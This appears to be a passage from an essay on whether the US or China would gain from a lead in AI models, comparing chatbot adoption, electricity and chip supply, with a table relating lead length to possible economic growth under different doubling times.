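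People have taken up AI much more quickly. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts ByteDance's chatbot at about 380 million monthly users and ChatGPT, four years after its launch, at more than twice as many weekly users. But these figures count chatbot users, not the factories or offices that companies have rebuilt around AI.

Slow adoption also delays the leader. If American businesses needed five years to reorganize around a new kind of AI, Chinese businesses with models seven months behind would be reorganizing for most of the same period. Factories, electricity and regulation might then matter more than model quality in determining which economy sped up first. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian argues that the extra electricity does little for China's AI models, because chips are the scarcer input, but would matter more for building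 robots and machinery. Forethought likewise expects a software-driven explosion to begin in the United States, but expects China and the Gulf states to be more heavily involved if the explosion also requires chip factories and robots.

If leads in output matched leads in models, the step model would show how far each lead could take a developer. The last two columns give the slowest doubling time in the first new mode that would let the leader pass through every later mode before others followed.

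| Lead | Growth if output doubles yearly | Growth if output doubles monthly | Slowest doubling time, hundredfold steps | Slowest doubling time, smooth path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (a close rival) | 6% | 2-fold | 4 days | 18 days |
| 7 months (the measured lag) | 50% | 128-fold | 26 days | 4 months |
| 14 months (without copying) | 2.2-fold | 16,000-fold | 7 weeks | 8 months |

Forethought expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. At that pace, even a 14-month lead would be too short, however closely the growth modes were spaced. With a doubling time of two or three months, a seven-month lead would be long enough if the growth modes formed a near-continuum, but not if they were separated by wide steps.
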